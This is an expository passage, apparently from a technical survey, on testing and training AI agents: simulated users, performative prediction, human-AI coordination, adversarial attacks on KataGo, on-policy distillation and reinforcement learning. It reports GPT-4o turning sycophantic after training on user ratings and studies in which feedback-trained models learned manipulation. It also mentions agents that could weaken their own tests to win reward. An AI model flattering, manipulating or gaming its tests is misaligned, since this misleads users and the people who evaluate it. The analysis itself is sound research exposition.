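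One pair of conversations illustrates the difference, with a customer who wants to return an air purifier but doesn't have the order number. The human participant typed only a name and postcode, ran into an authentication error, had to supply a user name, and was unsure which order it was. That conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, put the same name and postcode into a friendly sentence, and the agent found the order at once and settled the request in three turns. Since both customers supplied the same facts at first, some of the difference must come from chance or from how the agent handled the shorter message.

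An overall index measures how closely a simulator matches people on four groups of such features, on the agent's success rate, and on ratings of the agent. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 out of 100, while separate groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. Models that are better assistants were not reliably better simulators, except among OpenAI's GPT models.

Asking a simulator to behave more like a person does not reliably make it more realistic. The researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and show frustration, and tested it on 50 tasks. Polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on those tasks. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and frustration became rarer. The overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Across groups of tasks of similar difficulty,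 the average gap between the agent's success rate with the simulator and with people grew from 18 to 29 percentage points.

#### Failures that customers called successes

After each conversation, the participants said whether the agent had completed their task. Of the runs that τ-bench scored as failures, they judged 70.6% successful. Of the runs it scored as successes, they judged 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful. The two verdicts were weakly associated, at 0.17 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect agreement).

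This does not mean that τ-bench was wrong in 70.6% of those cases. Customers can't see the database, so they may leave satisfied even though the agent changed the wrong booking. They may also be pleased with a refund that the company's rules forbid. In other cases, the scoring program may have rejected an acceptable solution, or the task may have been one of those with known errors. The opposite disagreement can arise when the agent correctly refuses a request, because the database matches the expected result but the customer didn't get what they wanted. An airline needs to know both whether the database is correct and whether the customer is satisfied, and a score based only on the database measures only the first.

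#### Limits of the comparison

The participants in this study were also simulating customers, with needs that were not their own. Someone who has actually missed a flight may be angrier, but also knows the booking better than a participant reading it from an instruction sheet. A participant who misreads the sheet can ask for the wrong thing, and the program will then record a failure even though the agent did what was asked. Such mistakes could explain part of the lower success rate with people and some of the failures that participants judged to be successes.

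The researchers also filtered the conversations, keeping only those in which GPT-5 judged that the participant had played the role and completed the survey properly. In a test on 51 conversations, GPT-5 agreed with a researcher on 43. The filter removes careless participants, but it may also remove some of the confusion that real customers show.

People talked to only one agent model in the study. Zhou and colleagues repeated the simulations with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent and five of the simulators, and the simulators' ranking stayed largely the same. But no people talked to that agent, so it is unclear whether simulators exaggerate every agent's success by the same amount. If they do, developers can still use them to choose between agents. If some agents cope better than others with terse or annoyed customers, developers who rely on simulators could choose the wrong one. The participants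 were also mostly native English speakers, and three conversations per task are too few to draw strong conclusions about any single task.

### Difficult users by design

Some newer benchmarks deliberately include difficult users. Yang and colleagues built RUT-Bench around the six difficult behaviours they had looked for in WildChat, along with cooperative users. None of 19 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in more than 40% of its tasks overall, and nearly all did worse with difficult users. But a language model wrote the users' messages in advance, so a user's impatience doesn't depend on how the agent behaves. In the terms used for driving tests, the user is open-loop, although the agent's tools are closed-loop.

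The simulated users in Wang, Hu and colleagues' *InteractWeb-Bench* (2026) do respond. They ask an agent to build a website and come in four types: one gives hardly any details, one rambles, one describes colours and layouts by mood, and one makes contradictory demands. When the agent points out a contradiction, the last type has instructions to defend its demand briefly and then give in. This is a choice the benchmark's designers had to make, and real clients may instead give in at once or never.

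Every simulator involves such choices, and they can distort a score in either direction. A simulated user who never objects to a wrong guess probably makes an agent look worse, while one who volunteers every detail makes it look better. An interactive test can therefore still be unrealistic, like a driving simulator in which the other cars always give way. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people to check whether the agents rank in the same order.

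## People and opponents who adapt to the system

Some customers write three-word messages to any agent, and a test with enough different customers will include them. Other customers change how they write in response to the agent. If word gets around that an airline's assistant approves refunds whenever a message mentions a lawyer, many more messages will mention one, and recordings from before the launch could not have shown this. Adaptation like this gives each system its own distribution of user behavior, which sampling more users beforehand can't capture because that distribution doesn't exist until the system is in use.

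### Performative prediction

A bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, and the higher rate makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. Their theory replaces the fixed distribution of ordinary machine learning with D(θ), the distribution of cases and outcomes that arises when a model with parameters θ is in use. The model's expected loss in use is then

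PR(θ) = average of loss(Z; θ) over cases Z drawn from D(θ)

The parameters appear twice because they affect both the model's predictions and the cases it receives. A held-out test measures only the effect on predictions, since its cases reflect whichever model was in use when they were collected.

A model is performatively stable if it minimizes loss on the data that its deployment produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data that its own deployment produces.

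Suppose the bank predicts a single number θ, its average loss on loans in percent, and sets its interest rates accordingly. The actual average loss is 1 + aθ, so each percentage point of predicted loss adds *a* points of real loss. The bank regularly retrains by minimising squared error on its latest data, which sets the new prediction to the latest average:

new θ = 1 + a · (old θ)

The table starts from a prediction of 0. The error in use is the actual average loss minus the prediction.

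| Retraining | Prediction, a = 0.5 | Error in use | Prediction, a = 1.2 | Error in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 2.2 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.125 | 3.64 | 1.73 |

When *a* is 0.5, the predictions approach 2%, the point at which the predicted loss equals the real loss it causes. When *a* is 1.2, each retraining makes the next error 20% larger. Real borrowers would go elsewhere long before the losses became absurd, so the linear relationship can hold only for a while. In both cases, a held-out test on the latest data would show an average error close to zero at every retraining.

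Perdomo and colleagues prove a general condition for convergence. Let ε be the most that the distribution can move when the parameters change by one unit, measured by how far the data points have to shift on average. Let γ be the least curvature of the loss, and β the fastest rate at which its slope can change as the parameters or the data change. If

ε < γ / β

then retraining converges to a single stable model, and quickly. If ε is larger, it can fail to converge. For squared error in the bank example, γ and β are equal and ε is the size of *a*, so *a* has to lie between −1 and 1. Sudden reactions also break the condition. If all drivers avoid a road when an app predicts congestion and all take it otherwise, the app is wrong every time, and retraining only switches it back and forth between the two wrong answers.

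The stable model need not be the optimal one. In the bank example the two are the same, as long as the bank's predictions shift the average loss without changing its spread. Perdomo and colleagues give another example, a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. With one choice of numbers, the stable model predicts heads with 75% probability, which is correct. The optimal model predicts 83%, which raises the true probability to 77%. That prediction is too high, but its expected squared error is slightly lower (0.183 instead of 0.188) because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. A developer who minimises error in use may therefore have a reason to make people more predictable, whether or not that is good for them.

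Like DAgger's guarantee, the convergence proof requires a strongly convex loss, which limits its use for deep networks. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) lets the distribution depend on the network's predictions instead of its weights, which makes sense because people respond to the predictions. The original theory also assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same distribution both times. This is plausible when a bank has a steady stream of new applicants, but less so when someone works with the same robot every day and learns how it behaves.

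### Cooking with a stranger

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and serve it in a dish for a shared reward. Some agents learned by self-play, with a copy of themselves as the other cook, and some learned within a population of agents. Others practised with a model of a human cook, trained by behaviour cloning on recordings of people playing together.

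The agents trained with copies of themselves or within a population did very well with partners of their own kind and far worse with a simulated human cook they had not trained with. Sixty people then each played with one type of agent in five kitchens. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the other two types in three kitchens, and about as high as the better of them in the remaining two.

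Two copies of one agent that train together can settle on habits that a new partner doesn't know. In one kitchen, the self-play agents used only the top pot, so when a person started filling the bottom one, the agent stood waiting for soup from the top. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents relied on everyone walking in a particular direction for each part of the task, and they kept colliding with human partners until the humans gave way.

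The differences between agents were smaller with people than with the simulated cook. Carroll and colleagues guess that people learned the agents' habits and worked around them, for example by staying out of the corner that a self-play agent kept carrying its soup through. If so, adaptation helped the weaker agents, and testing them with a simulated partner that never adapts underestimated how well they work with people.

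#### Later studies with people

The human model in that experiment also behaved more randomly than a self-play partner, so the agents may have benefited from encountering more situations rather than from humanlike behaviour. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely because training in a population did not solve the problem. But later work suggests that enough variety among artificial partners does help. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), an agent trained with partners that followed different conventions played with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen and scored higher on average than an expert human partner (p = 0.045). *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) reports that, of six kinds of agent that played with 73 people, one trained with varied partners in varied kitchens got the best results.

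Coordination with people is still harder than coordination between agents. *OvercookedV2* (2025) reports that if a person leaves plates on several counters in the simplest kitchen, the agents from the 2019 study stand in a corner or keep picking up and putting down the same onion, although they could still make soup. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) tested newer methods with 40 people. Agents generally scored lower with people than with other agents, which the paper attributes to the participants' differing experience with the game. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) leaves open whether agents rank in the same order when paired with one another as when paired with people, which a planned study will test.

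The games in the 40-person study lasted 60 seconds, which left little time to adapt. Such results are therefore better evidence about unfamiliar partners than about partners who change.

#### Partners who change from one round to the next

Some robotics researchers have tried to model how an opponent adapts. In an experiment from the Stanford AI Lab, a robot learned to block air hockey shots from another robot that always aimed away from where the last block happened. The learner earned a bonus for blocks on the left, and by choosing where to block, it got its opponent to shoot left 41% of the time, up from about a third. The team had planned to test this policy against people, but it proved too brittle. A version that predicted the next shot without trying to influence it blocked 73% of a human player's shots, though that player followed the same aiming pattern as the robot opponent.

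Parekh and Losey (2022), in *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans*, point out that the earlier method assumed everyone reacts to the robot the same way. In their example, a robot and a person each build a tower of blocks, and the robot earns a reward if the towers match. When the robot keeps picking green, one person ignores it, a competitive one switches to orange, and a helpful one also picks green. Their robot learns several of these reaction patterns. In two user studies, a game of tag and the tower task, it earned more reward than robots using earlier methods.

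People and machines that adapt to each other can reach a stable outcome. *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (2023) describes three experiments in which they settled into equilibria, roughly points where neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone.

### Superhuman Go programs and a weak opponent

Carroll and colleagues expected unfamiliar players to matter less in competitive games than in cooperative ones. When one side's gain is the other's loss, an agent plans for the opponent's best reply, so an opponent who plays worse only improves the agent's result. In their example, the human makes a mistake in both kinds of game. The competitive agent expects a reward of 3 and gets 7, while the cooperative agent expects 8 and gets 1. This would explain why programs trained by self-play beat human experts without having trained against humans. But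 the argument assumes that the program judges positions correctly.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) showed that this assumption can fail badly. The researchers attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by self-play and searches ahead before each move, with the amount of search measured in "visits". The researchers trained an adversary solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

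Their first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, and the researchers blocked this attack with a hand-written rule. The next adversary got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captured the ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the level of the best humans, and 72% of 50 games at ten million visits per move. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

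The adversary plays Go badly enough to lose to amateurs. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from its games and used it, without a computer's help, to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

To see how a program can be so strong and so fragile, compare two quantities:

average strength = Σ P(opponent) × P(win against that opponent)

robustness = the lowest P(win against an opponent) over all opponents

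A program that always beats 999 of 1,000 possible strategies and always loses to the last one wins 99.9% of its games if all the strategies are equally common. An opponent who looks for weaknesses will find the last strategy and play it every time. Self-play improves results in the positions that two copies of the program reach, but it doesn't train either copy to set up positions that both misjudge. An idealised form of self-play converges to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, as Wang and colleagues note, but real training stops far short of that.

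#### Tests of the defences

KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from ring positions. The original adversary almost stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against the defended program at 4,096 visits. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences against newly trained adversaries: KataGo's training on ring positions, nine alternating rounds of attack and defence, and a new program built on a vision transformer, a different type of network from KataGo's.

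| Defence | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Practice positions (December 2023 network) | 4,096 | 65 |
| Practice positions (May 2024 network) | 65,536 | 56 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42 |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78 |

All four adversaries in the table used a variant of the ring. To a human, these variants differ only slightly and are about equally easy to counter. Another adversary learned a new trick that makes KataGo needlessly give away two stones, and it won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits.

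The defences did make attacks harder. One adversary won 81% of its games against the program from the nine rounds at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. The same program lost only a few percent of its games to the attacks it had trained against. A test made up of known attacks is a static benchmark for the defence. Such attacks are easy to stop, and a good score against them didn't protect the program from an opponent who kept looking for new ones.

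The attackers could play against a frozen copy of the program as often as they liked. A program that kept learning, or that limited access, would be harder to exploit. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports a similar but weaker result for a card game. Agents that were closely matched against each other differed by 28 points against a learner trained to exploit them, but this comparison rests on a single training run for each defence.

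### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

Chatbot users seldom try to exploit the model, but training on their reactions can create similar pressure. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

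OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. The company's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial, but together they weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. The ratings probably amplified the problem, since users sometimes prefer a more agreeable answer.

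The offline test results generally looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. A static test could have measured it, and OpenAI has since said it is adding such tests.

A larger static test would not have fixed the other failure. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing their reactions with those of other users. These users were having real conversations and seemed to like the model, but the comparison relied on thumbs-up ratings, stated preferences and usage, so it measured much the same thing as the new reward. If users approve of flattery, a model trained on approval will do well in such a trial because it flatters them, however many take part. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

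The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A thumbs-up can show that a user enjoyed being agreed with, but not that they later regretted the decision that followed.

OpenAI published no measurements with its account. The account describes how users' reactions changed the model but doesn't show that the model changed its users, so it covers only half of a feedback loop.

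#### Evidence for the rest of the loop

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations with language models for signs that the exchange might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Where there were signs that distortion had actually occurred, ratings were above average if it affected the user's picture of reality, but well below average if it affected their values or actions. This suggests that people sometimes notice a bad result and mark it down, but are less likely to do so when they have come to believe something false. The ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer.

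*Position* (2026) recounts reports of users in delusional spirals who took the assistant's supportive language as further evidence that they were right. These cases show how a feedback loop between user and assistant could form, but they don't establish how often this happens.

Training experiments support the other direction, from approval to behaviour. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that human preference data partly favour sycophantic answers. In simulations for *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), models trained on user feedback developed manipulative strategies to win positive ratings that standard evaluations could miss. But the effect depends on the reward. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) found that training against one particular reward model made a chatbot only slightly more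 sycophantic. That reward model was trained on data generated by a language model, so the result is weak evidence about user ratings.

### When the effect is too small to matter

Many systems hardly affect the people or things they make predictions about. A tumour looks the same whichever program examines the slide. If *a* is 0.05 in the bank example, the first retraining leaves an error of 0.05 points and the second an error of 0.0025, so ordinary retraining on recent data is enough. Perdomo and colleagues also prove that, for suitable losses, the distance between a stable model and an optimal one is at most proportional to ε. For such systems the objection is right, and a developer can treat the remaining shift as if the system had not caused it.

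The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) replies that the phenomenon is less rare than one may think, and mentions loan applicants who change their finances to suit the bank's model. But examples don't show how often the effect is large. *Performative Power* (2022) proposes measuring the effect by comparing people's data under a firm's current system with what their data would be if the firm acted differently. On a video platform, this could be the change in what viewers watch or creators produce when the platform changes its recommendations. A later review, *Performative Prediction* (2023), applies the idea to traffic forecasts. An app with a hundred users can't cause a traffic jam, but the same model could if most drivers in a city followed it. The size of the effect thus depends partly on the company's reach, and a pilot with a few users may not reveal it.

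The average effect can also be small when a few people are seriously affected. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the sycophancy update, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If the update had seriously affected one in 10,000 of them, that would have been 50,000 people, but the average would barely have changed. The average matters even less when a system has opponents, since one person who finds a winning trick can publish it.

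To measure the effect, a developer can give two versions to randomly chosen groups and track how each group's behaviour changes over several weeks, as well as which version people like. This works if users don't influence one another. Drivers share the same roads, so a traffic app would have to compare whole cities.

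## Training agents on their own experience

If an agent fails mainly in situations that its own actions lead to, its developers can let it act and then train it on those situations. DAgger used this approach in racing games, and closed-loop training used it for turns at junctions. In both cases, a human or programmed expert supplied the right action. Developers of language-model agents and robots often use other feedback because an expert's answers are expensive.

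| Feedback | What the agent gets from one run | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| An expert's labels | The right action in each situation it reached | An expert who can judge situations that experts avoid |
| A stronger model's probabilities | How likely the stronger model was to take each of the agent's actions | A stronger model that still performs well after the agent's mistakes |
| A reward | How well the run went, often as a single number | An outcome that a program can check and the agent can't easily fake |
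| Human intervention | An example of how a person recovered after taking control | A person who watches and notices the mistake in time |

### On-policy distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Usually the teacher writes the answers and the student learns to predict them token by token. This is a form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains an existing model further on written examples. It amounts to behaviour cloning, so the student gets no practice continuing from its own mistakes.

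On-policy distillation lets the student write instead. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), which names DAgger as an inspiration, describes the procedure:

1. The student writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the answer and computes the probability it would have given each token, after the same preceding text.
3. A program scores each token.
4. An update makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.
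5. The updated student writes new answers, and the cycle repeats.

The score in step 3 is

score = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

Suppose the student gives a token a probability of 40%. If the teacher gives it 1%, the score is −3.7, and if the teacher gives it 80%, the score is +0.7. Averaged over the tokens the student samples, the score is never above zero, and it is zero only when the two models assign the same probabilities.

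In one example, the student is asked how many whole ice cubes remain in a hot frying pan and treats the question as pure arithmetic. The teacher's probabilities penalise the tokens that begin the wrong line of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, because it is predictable from what the student has already written. A reward would have penalised the whole answer without locating the mistake.

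In on-policy distillation, most of the training time is spent generating the student's text, because the teacher can score a finished text in a single pass. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), scoring with three frozen models instead of one made each training step only 20% longer.

#### Cost and accuracy

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares the method with reinforcement learning. Both started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, which had already learned from a teacher's answers. The scores are for AIME'24, a mathematics contest.

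| Further training | AIME'24 (%) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4 | 1,800 |

Distillation won on both counts, but it needs a stronger model to imitate, and somebody has to train that one first.

Thinking Machines compared on-policy distillation with ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT). SFT on 400,000 prompts brought a similar model to 60% on AIME'24. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation, using about 77,000 prompts, then raised it to 70%. Extrapolating from the earlier gains, the company estimates that SFT would have needed about two million prompts to reach 70%. On that estimate, distillation needs about a ninth as much computation as SFT if the teacher's answers for SFT already exist, and about a thirtieth if they have to be generated.

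The ninefold saving depends on an extrapolation, because nobody ran the two-million-prompt training. The contest also has only 30 problems, so ten points correspond to three of them. Thinking Machines offers a training service that supports the method. Still, the extrapolation would have to be badly wrong to erase the saving.

#### When a better teacher does not help

A teacher model with higher scores can fail to improve its student. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a student with 1.5 billion parameters towards two different teachers. The first teacher was the student model itself after reinforcement learning, and the student closed more than 80% of the gap to it. The second was a model with 7 billion parameters from the same family, slightly better at mathematics than the first teacher, and the student did not improve.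 The researchers' explanation is that the larger model was trained on the same data with the same recipe as the student, so it had little new to teach it.

The teacher also helps less as the text gets longer. Li and colleagues took student answers of more than 16,000 tokens, cut them off at various points, and let the teacher continue. After 1,000 tokens of the student's text, the teacher's continuations were 37 percentage points more accurate than the student's. After 16,000 tokens, the advantage was two points. Some decline is natural, because less of the problem remains. But the teacher also has to provide the training signal at these late points, and when the researchers allowed answers of 10,000 or 15,000 tokens, training became unstable, starting at the ends of the answers.

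This matters for agents whose tasks run to hundreds of steps. Once a run has gone so wrong that the teacher could not rescue it, the teacher's guidance on what the student should do next is doubtful, and Li and colleagues doubt that on-policy distillation will extend cleanly to long tasks. One remedy they tested was to start with ordinary SFT on 200,000 of the teacher's answers, which made the student behave more like the teacher. On-policy distillation then worked considerably better than it did without this step.

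### Learning from a reward

Reinforcement learning needs no teacher because the agent learns from rewards. A software agent can edit a program, run the tests, and receive a reward of 1 if they pass. In a simulated web shop, the reward can depend on how well the agent's purchase fits the customer's request.

A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the agent attempt the same task several times and compares the results:

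advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from them. An agent that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will have at least one success in less than 1% of its groups of eight, which is a good reason to begin with SFT on successful attempts from another source.

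The reward also has to measure what the developer wants. An agent that can edit both the program and its tests may learn to weaken the tests, much as GPT-4o learned to flatter users who rewarded flattery. Token-by-token scores from a teacher model are harder to exploit, because text scores well only if the teacher assigns it a high probability, but the student will also copy the teacher's faults.

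#### Good where it practised

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train each language-model agent in one environment, then tested it in five: a web shop, a search task, a crafting game, a household described in text, and a grid world. The models had 3 or 7 billion parameters. An agent's score rose by 15 to 79 points out of 100 in the environment where it had trained. Its average score across the other four changed by between −3 and +7 points.

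The skills carried over well within one environment. Training the 7-billion-parameter agent only on easy shopping tasks raised its score on the hard ones from 17 to 78. But training the same model in the grid world lowered its web shop score from 29 to 10. The environments differ in what the agent observes and which commands it can give, so a policy that fits one closely may be useless in another. Testing only in the training environment would not have revealed this drop, even with new tasks and a closed loop.

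Training agents in several environments helped. Agents trained in one environment after another forgot little of what they had learned earlier, and those trained on a mixture of environments did consistently well.

### Does reinforcement learning generalise better than fine-tuning?

In 2025, Chu and colleagues concluded that "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes". When the rules of a task changed between training and testing, their models trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) performed much worse than those trained by reinforcement learning (RL). Several later experiments suggest that the data caused much of this difference.

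Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) used two such tasks in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the training prompts named the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right", and the test prompts replaced these words with numbers or symbols. In a card game, the jack, queen and king counted as ten in training and had other values in the test. Fine-tuned models' scores mostly dropped to near zero under the new instructions.

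The researchers then built a fake version of the test that told the model to answer in numbers but accepted only the old words. In Sokoban, the fine-tuned models did almost as well on it as in training, so they could still solve the puzzle but were ignoring the instruction. The instruction had always been the same in training, so the models could do well without using it. When each training example used random words for the four moves, the models learned to follow the instruction. Adding worked reasoning to the examples also let them solve harder puzzles and match or beat reinforcement learning.

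Short training can make SFT look worse than it is. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long written solutions. After one pass through the data, the model was much better at mathematics, little better elsewhere, and worse at following instructions. After eight passes, its score had risen from 44% before training to 63% on graduate-level science questions, and from 38% to 55% on programming. Several scores fell before they rose, so an experimenter who stopped early would have concluded that training on mathematics helped little with other subjects. The gains depended on good solutions and a capable model. The trained models also became more willing to answer harmful requests.

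Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) also tend to get different amounts of data. In reinforcement learning the model may generate eight answers to each problem, while the fine-tuned model gets one. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave both methods the same number of answers to mathematics problems, about 138,000, of which about 98,000 were wrong. SFT then did about as well as reinforcement learning on twelve tests outside mathematics, and better than it with the best mixture of sources.

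But the reinforcement-learned model had written 90% of that mixture, and a larger model had written the rest. Lin and colleagues also took their worked reasoning from a model already trained with reinforcement learning on the same tasks. These results show that SFT can pass on what reinforcement learning has found, but not that a developer could have skipped the reinforcement learning, since the answers came mostly from models trained that way.

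Some of the measured gap may come from answer formatting rather than reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test where most questions have ten options, Hou and colleagues report scores of 45.7% for the model trained by reinforcement learning and 1.1% for one fine-tuned on a larger model's answers. Guessing would give about 10%, so a score of 1.1% suggests that the fine-tuned model often failed to put its answer in the form that the scoring program expected.

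Most of these experiments also use single questions and small models. Among those that challenge the slogan, Sokoban is the only task where an action changes what the model sees next, so these experiments are weak evidence about which method makes better agents.

### Forgetting

Training on a new task can damage a network's performance on old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The evidence for learning from one's own attempts is clearer here. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions or software tool use, and a simulated robot arm to pick up a can. They trained dozens of models with different settings so that they could compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) at equal performance on the new task. Reinforcement learning hardly changed scores on unrelated older tasks,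 while SFT lowered them substantially.

Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 70% of the time and by method B 10% of the time, and fails otherwise. Rewarding correct answers can shift the 20% of failures to A and B without moving the other 80%. If the written examples all use B, SFT has to move 90% of the probability to B. Both trained models always solve the problem, but SFT has changed the model's outputs far more, and may also have changed much else that the network does.

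The researchers measured this change with the KL divergence, which measures how far two probability distributions differ. In a small experiment with images of digits, the divergence from the original model on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used. For the language models it accounted for 71%. They also constructed the set of correct labels closest to the digit network's original behaviour, and SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. So the advantage comes from the choice of training answers, and reinforcement learning has it because it trains on the model's own attempts, which are never far from what the model already does.

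The divergence is probably not the whole explanation. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compares the two methods for training the same language model to answer science questions, and reports that the divergence does not fully predict forgetting. SFT disrupted more of the model's internal circuits, but the model also learned the new task faster with SFT.

Speed matters when a model must learn facts it can't discover by trying answers, such as the contents of a company's documents. Thinking Machines fine-tuned a model on the company's internal documents. The model's accuracy on questions about them rose from 18% to 43%, but its instruction-following score fell from 85% to 45%. With 30% ordinary chat data mixed in, the model scored 79% on instructions and 36% on the documents. On-policy distillation, with an earlier version of the model as the teacher, then raised these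 scores to 83% and 41%. For agents that learn one task after another, *TSRL* (2026) proposes adding updates from an expert's demonstrations during reinforcement learning, and reports less forgetting.

### A correlated and changing stream

An agent's experience is hard to train on because it is not i.i.d. Consecutive frames of a game look nearly the same, so a batch of them has a small effective sample size, and each update moves the network towards fitting whatever is on screen. The data distribution also changes whenever the policy changes.

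Experience replay deals with the first problem. The agent stores its experiences and trains on random draws from the store, which mixes moments from many games. Pomerleau's store of 200 road scenes did much the same for ALVINN. The Atari agents in *Human-Level Control through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) stored their latest million steps of play. In Breakout, the agent scored about 317 with replay and about 10 without it.

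A drawback of reusing old experiences is that they come from old policies. This does little harm to a network that estimates the value of actions, since it can learn from an action's result regardless of which policy chose the action. It is a bigger problem for methods such as GRPO, which adjust the probabilities of the agent's recent choices. GRPO therefore weights each token by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the version that generated it. It also limits how much this ratio can affect an update, so that a stale batch can't change the model too much.

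Data can go stale quickly. Thinking Machines fine-tuned a model on answers it had just written. This should have changed nothing, but the model's score for following instructions fell. A likely reason is that any finite batch differs a little from the model's average behaviour, so the first update moves the model slightly. After that, it is learning from the answers of a different model. On-policy distillation avoids this by having the student write new answers after every update, while the teacher stays fixed.

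Besides forgetting what it knew, a network can lose the ability to learn new things. *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) showed this in networks trained on long sequences of image-recognition tasks and on reinforcement-learning problems. With standard methods, the networks got worse at learning new tasks, until they learned no better than a shallow network. Continually resetting a small fraction of the least-used units to random values worked as a remedy. These networks went through far more changes of task than a language model does in a few rounds of further training, so the effect may matter less there than for an agent that keeps learning for years.

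### Robots that practise

A failed attempt in a software environment uses a little computing time. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI* that a robot's attempt takes time and energy, wears down equipment, and often requires a person to supervise and put everything back. A failure can also break something or leave the robot in a position it can't continue from.

The robotics company Physical Intelligence reduced the number of attempts its robots needed by combining them with other data. Its *π\*0.6* (2025) is a network that turns camera images and instructions into movements. It learns from human demonstrations, from the robot's own attempts, and from corrections in which a person takes over by remote control when the robot is going wrong. A second network estimates how close each situation is to success, and a program uses these estimates to label each action as better or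 worse than expected. The first network trains on all the actions with their labels. When the robot is in use, this network receives the "better than expected" label as an input, so that it produces actions of that kind. Bad attempts are useful too, because the network learns to tell them apart from good ones.

The robots folded laundry, assembled boxes and made espresso. On some of the hardest tasks, the training more than doubled the number of successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The company ran these tests itself, on only a few tasks. The method also combines practice with corrections, so the figures don't separate their effects. The corrections have an advantage over further demonstrations because they start where the robot went wrong.

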